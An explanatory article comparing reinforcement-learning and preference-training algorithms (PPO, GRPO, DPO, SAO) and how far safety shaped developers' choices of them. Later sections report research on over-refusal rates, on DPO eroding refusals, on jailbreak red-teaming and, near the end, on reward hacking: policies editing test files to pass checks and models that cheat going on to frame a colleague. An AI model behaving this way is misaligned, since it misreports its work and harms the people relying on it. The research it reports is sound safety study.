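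The DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that attempts at these tasks were so long that the team divided them into pieces, which made averaging difficult. GRPO relies on every answer in a group starting from the same prompt. If one attempt has three pieces and another has seven, the later pieces start with different work already done, so the average result is a poor guide to how well any one piece should have gone. A critic avoids this problem because it makes a separate prediction for each piece, based on where that piece starts.

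The other reason is waiting time. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method Zhipu used to train GLM-5.2 on agent tasks.

In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating attempts while others update the policy, so machines needn't sit idle until the slowest attempts finish. GRPO limits this benefit because it can't calculate any advantages until the whole group is complete. If seven of eight attempts take ten minutes and the eighth takes an hour, the first seven must wait 50 minutes while updates from other tasks change the policy. By the time the group is ready, most of it comes from an outdated policy.

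SAO makes one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes. This requires an accurate critic, so Hou and colleagues trained the critic in advance and updated it twice for every policy update. They also froze its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, because these had made the critic's training unstable. When calculating advantages, SAO skips text that the model didn't write, such as program output.

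SAO also handles outdated text more strictly than ordinary clipping does, by completely ignoring any token whose ratio ρ falls outside a set range. The researchers added this filter to GRPO as well, so readers can separate the filter's effect from that of SAO's other changes. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, with Python available as a tool.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with the filter | SAO |
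|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

SAO beat ordinary GRPO by about 16 points on average, but the filter accounts for roughly 12 of them. Ordinary GRPO's scores come from before it collapsed, which happened after about 160 steps. Filtered GRPO is the fairer comparison, and SAO beat it by about four points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, SAO scored 29.8% and filtered GRPO 27.0%.

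All these runs used 128 attempts per update. Wei and colleagues also found that PPO did better on terminal tasks at that size, so the two studies are consistent. Neither shows that SAO would still do better with much larger batches.

A critic doesn't guarantee stable training either. VAPO, an earlier method with a critic, collapsed after about 90 steps when trained without the filter. Training all of SAO's critic instead of freezing its attention layers lowered the AIME score from 97.3% to 90.6%, below filtered GRPO's.

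GLM-5.2 scored higher than GLM-5.1, but the published results don't show how much of the improvement came from the critic. Zhipu's announcement, *GLM-5.2*, reports that scores rose from 63.5 to 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computing tasks, and from 58.4 to 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Zhipu also extended the model's context and changed its architecture, and it published no version trained with GRPO for comparison.

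### Starting without a trained critic

Other developers can't simply copy SAO, because neither its pretrained critic nor the procedure for making it is public. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company JD.com trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and with a version of SAO without the pretrained critic. That version's critic started as a copy of the policy and got only ten steps of warm-up training.

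The two methods had different strengths. The table shows the model's accuracy on the AIME competitions from 2024 to 2026, both when it answered directly and when it could run Python programs as it worked.

| Task and training step | GRPO's lead over SAO without a pretrained critic |
|---|---|
| Direct answers, step 100 | 9.9 points |
| Direct answers, step 200 | 11.1 points |
| Direct answers, step 500 | 1.7 points |
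| Python tool, step 100 | 6.0 points |
| Python tool, step 500 | −1.4 points |

The critic's early predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average. Bai and colleagues measured the critic's explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than that guess. When the policy began to learn, explained variance was about −3 for direct answers and −5 for tool use. It reached zero at about step 30 for direct answers and step 36 for tool use, and until then the critic's errors misdirected the policy's updates.

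The team's remedy, a method called Li2SAO, starts with GRPO. The policy learns from groups of eight answers while the critic trains on the same groups. Once the critic can reliably tell successful answers from failed ones, training switches permanently to one answer per prompt. The switch happened at about step 140 in both tasks.

Li2SAO finished with 67.0% on direct answers and 64.6% on tool use, compared with 63.6% and 61.8% for GRPO. These margins are small for a set of 90 problems, and the experiments used only one small family of models. The larger early difference is better evidence that developers should not let an untrained critic guide the policy.

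Researchers are also trying to reduce the computing resources critics need, or to use critics only when they help. Wei and colleagues describe several such methods from 2026. SPPO makes one prediction for a whole answer instead of one for every token. Another method builds the critic into the policy's network, which avoids storing a second large model. EVPO uses explained variance to choose between the critic's prediction and an average of sampled rewards.

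## How far safety is a reason for the choice

Several developers use DPO or GRPO to make their models safer, so it is easy to assume that safety influenced their choice of algorithm. That assumption combines three separate claims:

- A developer trains its model for safety.
- A developer uses DPO or GRPO in that training.
- A developer chose DPO or GRPO because it expected the algorithm to make the model safer.

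A published safety dataset shows that a developer trains for safety, and a description of the training stages shows which algorithm it used, but neither shows why the developer chose that algorithm. A developer may choose an algorithm for its low cost and then use it for safety training.

A developer could show that it chose an algorithm for safety by saying so, or by publishing a test in which it trained models with different algorithms and picked the algorithm whose model gave the fewest harmful answers. The most convincing evidence would be a developer paying more for an algorithm because it was safer, since cost couldn't explain that choice.

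### Safety in the founding papers

The DPO paper mentions safety only as a general aim of preference training. In the abstract, Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO itself as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight".

Their experiments don't test safety either. The dialogue experiment came closest, because it used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, but the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge how helpful the answers were and reported no separate measure of harmlessness. The paper ends with open questions about unfamiliar inputs and over-optimisation. Both matter for safety, but the researchers discuss them only as questions about performance.

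*DeepSeekMath* doesn't discuss harmful answers, and neither its training data nor its tests cover safety. It does use the word "misalignment", but for a weakness in how fine-tuned models reason about problems.

Shao and colleagues come closest to discussing safety in a remark about unreliable rewards. They point out that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps, and that current algorithms rely fully on the rewards they receive. They hope future work will produce algorithms that can cope with such errors, which they call "weak-to-strong" alignment methods. The term comes from OpenAI's research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. This is an important safety problem, but neither GRPO nor PPO solves it.

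### Safety training in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of Meta's safety training. The developers tracked how often the model broke Meta's safety policies and how often it refused harmless requests. They tried to keep both rates low, because a model that refused everything would never break a policy but would be useless.

Meta's developers collected adversarial prompts, which are requests for something harmful, and borderline prompts, which look similar but should get a helpful answer. One borderline prompt was a request for ways to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend. Most of the data came from people working for outside suppliers, and Meta built AI tools to help find their mistakes. Meta also used language models to generate more adversarial prompts. The developers found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity.

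Meta first mixed this data into supervised fine-tuning and found it highly effective when the balance between adversarial and borderline examples was right. It then added both types to the preference pairs for DPO to reinforce what the model had learned. The best mixture depended on the model's size. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe.

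The developers also found that DPO taught safety best when the two answers in a pair were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Orthogonal answers point at right angles to each other and have little in common. This makes sense because DPO pushes the model towards one answer and away from the other, and these pushes partly cancel when the answers are similar. Meta was therefore adapting its safety data to suit DPO.

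Meta describes its safety training as an extension of its general fine-tuning method, for which it had chosen DPO because of cost and quality. It gave no separate safety reason for using DPO and published no comparison of how often models trained with DPO and PPO broke the safety policies. Meta probably used DPO in safety training simply because it was already using it for general fine-tuning.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

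Microsoft also used DPO to make its Phi-3 models safer. These are small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a cycle that the developers repeated several times:

1. They put together safety data.
2. They mixed it with other training data and used it in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
3. They tested the resulting models for safety and general quality.
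4. An independent team at Microsoft attacked the most promising versions.
5. The developers used the weaknesses this team found to plan the next round of data.

The attackers asked for harmful content directly, disguised requests with simple codes, and used published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They also tried long conversations that began innocently and gradually became more dangerous.

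When the attackers found a new risk, Microsoft created data to address it and used that data for either supervised fine-tuning or DPO, depending on which worked better. This is the closest any of these developers came to choosing a method on safety grounds, but Microsoft gave no reason for using DPO instead of PPO.

Harmful content fell by 75% on average after several rounds, measured on prompts the attackers had used. This drop can't be attributed to DPO alone, because the figure covers the whole cycle, including the new data and the supervised fine-tuning.

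Microsoft's public data included Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset whose creators had used it with a version of PPO. The same data can therefore serve either algorithm. Microsoft used both datasets again for a later model, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024).

Models trained with DPO can behave very differently on safety. The table shows Microsoft's results on XSTest, a public test with 200 harmful prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer.

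| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small, 7 billion | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium, 14 billion | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3-medium and Llama 3 refused similar shares of the harmful prompts, but Phi-3-medium refused about five times as many harmless ones. Meta's borderline prompts may explain part of this difference, because they train a model not to refuse harmless requests. The models also differ in size and pretraining, so the test can't isolate the effect of the safety data. But it does show that a developer's use of DPO is a poor guide to how safe or overcautious its model will be.

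### The harmlessness reward in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used GRPO for safety in R1's last training stage. The developers collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and trained a safety reward model to tell the two apart. They trained another reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching reward model scored its answers. The helpfulness score depended only on the final answer, while the safety score also depended on the reasoning that led to it.

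DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 steps to avoid reward hacking. This also limited how much safety training R1 received through reinforcement learning, and switching to PPO would not have removed the limit.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives no safety reason for using GRPO. The safety reward model it describes could also have worked with PPO, since that model scores each answer without reference to the others in a group.

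DeepSeek's decision to avoid neural reward models for reasoning tasks is more relevant to safety, because a model that learns to exploit its reward may behave in ways its developers didn't want. But DeepSeek gave practical reasons for the decision, including that retraining reward models takes more resources and complicates training, and the decision didn't depend on using GRPO.

### Safe RLHF and its cheaper successors

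Some researchers have designed training methods specifically for safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) starts with a problem in ordinary preference labels. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. An annotator who can give only one label has to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more.

Dai and colleagues, who work at Peking University, therefore separated the two judgements. Annotators marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness data. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Training then has to

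maximise the average of R(x, y), while keeping the average of C(x, y) + d at or below 0

where d is a setting that makes the safety limit stricter or looser. In practice the policy learns from a combined score, R − λC. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in PPO's advantage estimate.) The weight λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.5, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.5, the detailed answer scores 1.25 and the refusal scores 0, so training favours the harmful answer. If the policy's answers remain too harmful on average, λ rises. When λ reaches 2, the detailed answer scores −1 and the refusal scores 3, so training favours the refusal.

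The limit applies only to the average cost. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which is acceptable when d is 0 even though one answer is very harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer but found this difficult with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods with stricter limits, including HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe.

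Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds of training. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find new prompts. Human evaluators judged the model more helpful and less harmful after training. Safe RLHF adds a cost model to a version of PPO, so designing for safety made the method more expensive than ordinary RLHF.

Other researchers then looked for cheaper ways to do the same thing. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) criticises the reinforcement learning approach as expensive and often unstable. Its method alternates between DPO and adjusting λ. SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, is simpler still. *BSO* (2026) describes several methods of this kind and says they build safety into DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning.

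SafeDPO starts with preference pairs in which each answer is also labelled safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them so that the safe answer becomes the preferred one. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, it also adds a safety margin to the DPO loss, so the policy has to favour the safe answer more strongly before the loss becomes small.

In the earlier DPO example, the better answer's implicit reward was 0.3 higher than the worse one's, which gave the pair a weight of 0.43. If one answer were safe and the other unsafe, and the safety margin were 1 (an invented figure), the weight would be σ(1 − 0.3), or about 0.67, so the pair would change the policy more.

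Swapping the answers changes the data, so it would work with PPO too. Xu and colleagues labelled their safety data by a similar rule and used it with both DPO and PPO. SafeDPO's labels and margin are therefore designed for safety, but it uses DPO to reduce cost.

Other safety researchers give similar reasons for using DPO. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as a "simple and effective alternative to RLHF" that is widely used for safety. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) presents it as a more streamlined option when resources are limited. Both papers report weaknesses in DPO's safety training and propose changes to address them. These researchers were attracted to DPO by its simplicity and modified it for safety reasons.

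None of the developers in the earlier comparison of open models reported using Safe RLHF or SafeDPO. Microsoft trained on BeaverTails, a dataset that shares authors with Safe RLHF, but used ordinary DPO.

### OpenAI's safety methods

Some of the methods OpenAI has used in its products were designed for safety. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them. A language model checks whether short statements about each answer are true, such as that it contains an apology or criticises the user for asking. A simple formula turns the results into a score, which OpenAI adds to the ordinary reward model's score during PPO training.

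Rule-based rewards give developers detailed control over how a model refuses. They also save labour, because a company that changes its safety policy can rewrite the rules without collecting new human labels. OpenAI said in July 2024 that it had used rule-based rewards in its safety training since GPT-4.

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety policies. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant policy and refers to the policy in its reasoning. The developers keep the best examples, remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these edited examples, so it learns to recall the policy. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using a judge model that has access to the policy. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models, starting with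 o1, but didn't disclose the reinforcement learning algorithm.

OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning because it was concerned that rewarding particular reasoning could encourage the model to write deceptive reasoning. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning to its safety reward model. This difference is important for safety, but it doesn't depend on the algorithm, since developers can show or hide the reasoning with either PPO or GRPO.

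### Cheaper training as an indirect benefit

A developer might choose DPO or GRPO to save money and still make AI safer as a result. The argument for this has five premises:

1. DPO and GRPO make alignment training cheaper.
2. When alignment training is cheaper, more developers do it.
3. Those developers use it to make their models safer.
4. More researchers can afford to study alignment, and their findings improve later models.
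5. These benefits outweigh any harm from making training cheaper in general.

There is good evidence that DPO lowers costs, but the evidence is weaker for GRPO, whose savings depend on the size of the critic and the number of answers in each group. GRPO also spread mainly as a way to train reasoning, so much of the training it made cheaper was not for alignment.

Lower costs lead more developers to do alignment training only if some would otherwise have skipped it. Meta could afford PPO and would probably have trained Llama 3 on human preferences anyway, but a university group with 16 GPUs might not have done such training without a cheaper method. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training models on human preferences, which matters most for small groups like this.

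The assumption that developers will use this training for safety is the weakest step in the argument. Many developers use preference training to make models more helpful or more capable. Tunstall and colleagues said their work on Zephyr dealt with helpfulness and didn't consider whether the model would produce harmful answers or illegal advice. Ai2 used DPO in Olmo 3 explicitly to improve the model's abilities. Both models show what cheap preference training makes possible, but neither is an example of a developer using the savings to make a model safer.

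There is better evidence that cheap training helps researchers. In their survey, Liu and colleagues argue that DPO could "democratize alignment research" and list several variants designed for safety. Researchers can develop and test a method like SafeDPO without building a full reinforcement learning system. However, many studies of such methods use small models, so their findings may not apply to the largest ones.

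Money saved on training can also go into making models more capable. When reinforcement learning became cheaper, developers did far more of it, as Reflection AI's long training run for Beam shows, rather than keeping their budgets fixed and spending the savings on safety. Cheaper training also makes safety training cheaper to undo, and DeepSeek warns that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its protections.

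Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, considered a similar argument about RLHF itself in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Critics had said that RLHF sped up AI development by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano defended his early work on it, arguing that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise a model whose actions people can't easily evaluate. He also thought RLHF had sped up AI only modestly, because developers could have made models useful in other ways.

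This defence applies only partly to DPO and GRPO. When they appeared, researchers already had a basic method that worked. The new methods made it available to more people, which is valuable if those people work on problems that RLHF leaves unsolved. Christiano also warned against assuming that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and said that alignment research should address real alignment problems. By that standard, cheaper training benefits safety only if someone spends the savings on safety.

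The indirect argument is therefore plausible for research but weak for most released models. The table of developers' stated reasons also contains no claim that they chose a cheap method so that more models would be safe. They described lower costs as a benefit to themselves or to other developers.

### What silence can show

Developers may have reasons that they don't publish, so the absence of a stated safety reason doesn't prove that they had none. How strongly it suggests this depends on what such documents normally include.

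*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences and recorded the values their authors used to justify the work. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

The DPO and GRPO papers fit this pattern. Researchers in this field usually justify a new algorithm by its performance and efficiency, even if they also care about safety. Their silence on safety is therefore weak evidence about what they thought privately. (Birhane and colleagues' sample ended in 2019, and discussion of AI's risks has become more common since then.)

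Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek all described their safety data, tests and remaining weaknesses at length, but none gave safety as a reason for choosing its algorithm. This omission means more than it would in a document that barely mentioned safety, because the companies could easily have included such a reason, and it would have been good publicity.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer had a safety reason, and only developers with such a reason mention one. If 20% of developers with a safety reason would mention it in a short paper on an algorithm, finding no mention there lowers the chance to about 44%. If 80% would mention it in a report with a long section on safety, finding no mention there lowers the chance to about 17%.

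Even a detailed report can leave out work the developer did. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* described R1 as a model without extensive safety training. DeepSeek's first report on R1 had mentioned a harmlessness reward but not the amount of data behind it, and only the revised version gave the figure of 106,000 labelled prompts. Outside researchers could still reasonably call 400 steps of mixed preference training limited, but when they judged R1's safety training, they did not know how much safety data DeepSeek had used.

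## What the change of method does to safety

Choosing an algorithm for its cost may also change how safe the model is. DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training is meant only to teach refusal. With GRPO, the main worry is that models learn to cheat on automatic checks. PPO would probably teach the same behaviour, because the problem comes from the checks.

### How a preferred answer can lose probability

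The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so both answers in a pair can become less likely while training appears to go well. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers, as in Song and colleagues' counterexample, and these may be harmless or much worse.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a dangerous request. Two are refusals, and the third gives the harmful help. A judge prefers refusal A to the other refusal because it is more polite. The table shows invented probabilities before DPO and two possible results after it, with β set to 0.1.

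| | Before DPO | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.40 |
| Refusal B (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.02 |
| Harmful answer (not in the data) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

In both results, the odds of refusal A over refusal B rise from 2 to 20, so the loss is the same. But the model still refuses 90% of the time in the first result and only 42% in the second.

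Earlier researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, on training with many examples at once, or on the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it happens even when a small model is trained with DPO on a single prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement and has one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

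| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |

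In the last row, a large fall was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same word, such as "yes" without the capital. The dangerous cases are those where the preferred and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing.

This happens because of how a language model chooses a token. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and stores another list for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives their inner product. When answers are one token long, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

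As an invented example, suppose each list has two entries, the first for how affirmative a word is and the second for how common it is. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). Moving the hidden embedding by that amount changes the score of "Yes" by +3, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −3. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most. (Training also changes the tokens' own lists, which this example leaves out.)

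### A model trained to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tested whether this could undo safety training. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in a public test set called SORRY-Bench, the model generated two answers and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. The researchers always ranked a refusal above an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model ranked them.

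| Model | Unsafe prompts refused before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall, because the training made no attempt to keep the models helpful. The models had also written the training answers themselves, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, so matching the data to the model doesn't prevent the problem.

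For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO therefore pushed the model away from one refusal and towards another, as it had with "No" and "Never".

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues devised the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ⟨H_w, H_w⟩

H_w is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred answer, H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the brackets stand for the inner product. Suppose H_w is (3, 1). If H_l is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10, or 3. If H_l is (−2, 3), the score is −3 − 10, or −13. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and that the preferred answer is expected to lose more probability.

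The CHES score predicted the problem well. The researchers ran DPO separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost. Comparing the wording of the two answers did not help find the harmful pairs. Calculating the scores takes one pass over the dataset, so the filter takes little compute.

In the refusal experiment, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rates fell again when the researchers kept more. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, as Meta did for Llama 3, also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than the filter did.

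Throwing away at least 85% of the data is wasteful if people have labelled it. A developer could avoid much of this waste by pairing refusals with harmful answers from the start, because those pairs tended to have low scores. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. This agrees with Meta's finding that DPO improved safety most when the two answers in a pair had little in common.

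The experiment used two small models and trained them only on unsafe prompts, so it doesn't show that DPO usually makes models less safe. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that likelihood displacement is often harmless there. But a falling DPO loss is no evidence of safer behaviour, so a developer has to check by counting refusals on fresh prompts.

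PPO has some protection against this failure because it trains on the policy's current outputs. In the three-answer example, the harmful answer would appear in more than half the samples once its probability reached 0.58. A competent reward model would score it low, and the updates would then make it less likely. Online and iterative DPO offer similar protection because a judge can mark the new harmful answer as worse than a refusal. This may help explain why iterative DPO and PPO produced much safer models than ordinary DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

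### What developers lose without a separate reward model

Developers can test a separate reward model before they train a policy on it. They can give it a thousand pairs of answers, each with one refusal and one dangerous answer, and count how often it scores the dangerous one higher. If it does badly, they can correct the data and retrain it. They can also reuse it to screen another model's training data, to score answers from a later version of the policy, or to investigate why a finished model behaves badly.

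Such tests are still possible with DPO, because anyone with both the policy and the reference model can calculate the implicit reward for any answer. But this reward reflects the preference data only after DPO has trained the policy, so a developer can't check it before training. It also changes whenever further training changes the policy. GRPO with a reward model keeps the separate model and its benefits.

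The implicit reward may also be less reliable on unfamiliar text, a question that Rafailov and colleagues left open. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same preference pairs, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often the explicit and implicit rewards each ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one.

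The explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward performed about equally well on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and a maximum of 7%.

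They also changed one thing at a time. In one test, they trained both rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated them on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the prompts from the training dataset but used answers written by a different model. The implicit reward did worse both times, possibly because it depends on the policy's probability for an entire text, and learning to write good answers may be harder than learning to recognise them.

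The difference also affected the trained models. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on a small Gemma model, using either an explicit reward model or the first DPO policy's implicit reward to judge new answers. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length.

| Judge of the new answers | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
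| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

After the first DPO run, the explicit reward model produced nearly four times as much further improvement. But Lin and colleagues tested general helpfulness, not how often the models gave harmful answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) goes further and calls generalisation a "critical challenge" for the implicit reward, though an average drop of 3% hardly justifies such strong language. Ranking two finished answers is also different from writing a safe one, and Google DeepMind found in experiments that policies can be good at one and worse at the other.

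Explicit reward models have serious flaws too. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, these models also have to score unfamiliar answers during reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO make scoring mistakes more dangerous by raising the probability of answers the reward model overrates. Ordinary DPO doesn't generate answers during training, so it can't search for overrated ones, although it can still over-optimise its implicit reward.

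A separate reward model gives developers a chance to find errors, but the policy can also learn to exploit it. How much it helps safety depends on whether developers test it thoroughly, including on the strange answers the policy produces late in training.

### Cheating on automatic checks

Automatic checks are easier to inspect than reward models because a programmer can read them line by line, but they can still have loopholes. In a coding task, the policy may learn to pass the tests by editing the test file instead of solving the problem.

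Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Two pass by editing the test file, and six honest attempts fail. GRPO gives each cheating attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each honest attempt −0.58. PPO with an accurate critic, which predicts 0.25 before the attempt, gives +0.75 and −0.25 when λ is 1. Both algorithms make cheating more likely, because the reward is wrong and is the only information they have about what the developer wanted.

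GRPO's difficulty bias may make rare cheats spread slightly faster, but it also helps the policy learn from rare honest solutions, so the net effect on safety is unclear.

Ordinary DPO trains only on answers that have already been written, so the policy has no opportunity to discover a way to cheat. It could still learn to cheat from the data if a judge had preferred an answer that used a cheat. But developers mostly use DPO and verifiable rewards for different stages of training, so choosing DPO for preferences doesn't remove the risk that the policy will discover a cheat in a later reasoning stage.

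### From cheating to wider misalignment

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models information about ways to cheat and then trained them with reinforcement learning on its own coding tasks. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests, a result known as emergent misalignment.

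Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute note that outsiders don't know the details of Anthropic's training methods or tasks. The experiment therefore can't show whether the choice of algorithm mattered. PPO would probably reward the same cheats, and the wider misalignment appears to result from learning to cheat.

The institute's team tried to reproduce the result with open models and DAPO, the modified version of GRPO. They used programming problems that the policy could pass in any of three dishonest ways. Passing the tests earned 4 points and using the right format for reasoning earned 1, so test results dominated the reward. The researchers told the models about the cheats in one of two ways:

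- In the first version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them.
- In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the model beforehand on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the cheats. The prompt didn't mention them.

In the first version, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, despite the instruction not to. In the second, both Olmo 3 models learned to cheat but OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how the Olmo models behaved after the second version of the training. The overall score is the average rate of misaligned behaviour across six tests, one of which measures whether the model will frame a colleague.

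| Model | Overall misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 3 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 3 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

In the worst run, the test about framing a colleague accounted for more than four fifths of the average score, so the misalignment was much narrower than a reader might assume from that score. The researchers also trained models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model that could cheat was clearly more misaligned than these. The evidence was weaker for the smaller one, because it became slightly misaligned even without cheating.

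The invented documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Combining the documents with the prompts made GPT-OSS-120B less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the training reliably taught models to cheat but did not reliably cause wider misalignment.

Developers who use GRPO often remove the KL penalty, but keeping a moderate one was not a dependable safeguard in the first version of the experiment. Models learned to cheat under most settings whether the penalty coefficient β was 0, 0.005 or 0.02. A stronger penalty also seemed to make cheating harder to detect, though this finding is tentative. With β at 0.02, Olmo 3 32B more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated.

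### Reward-seeking

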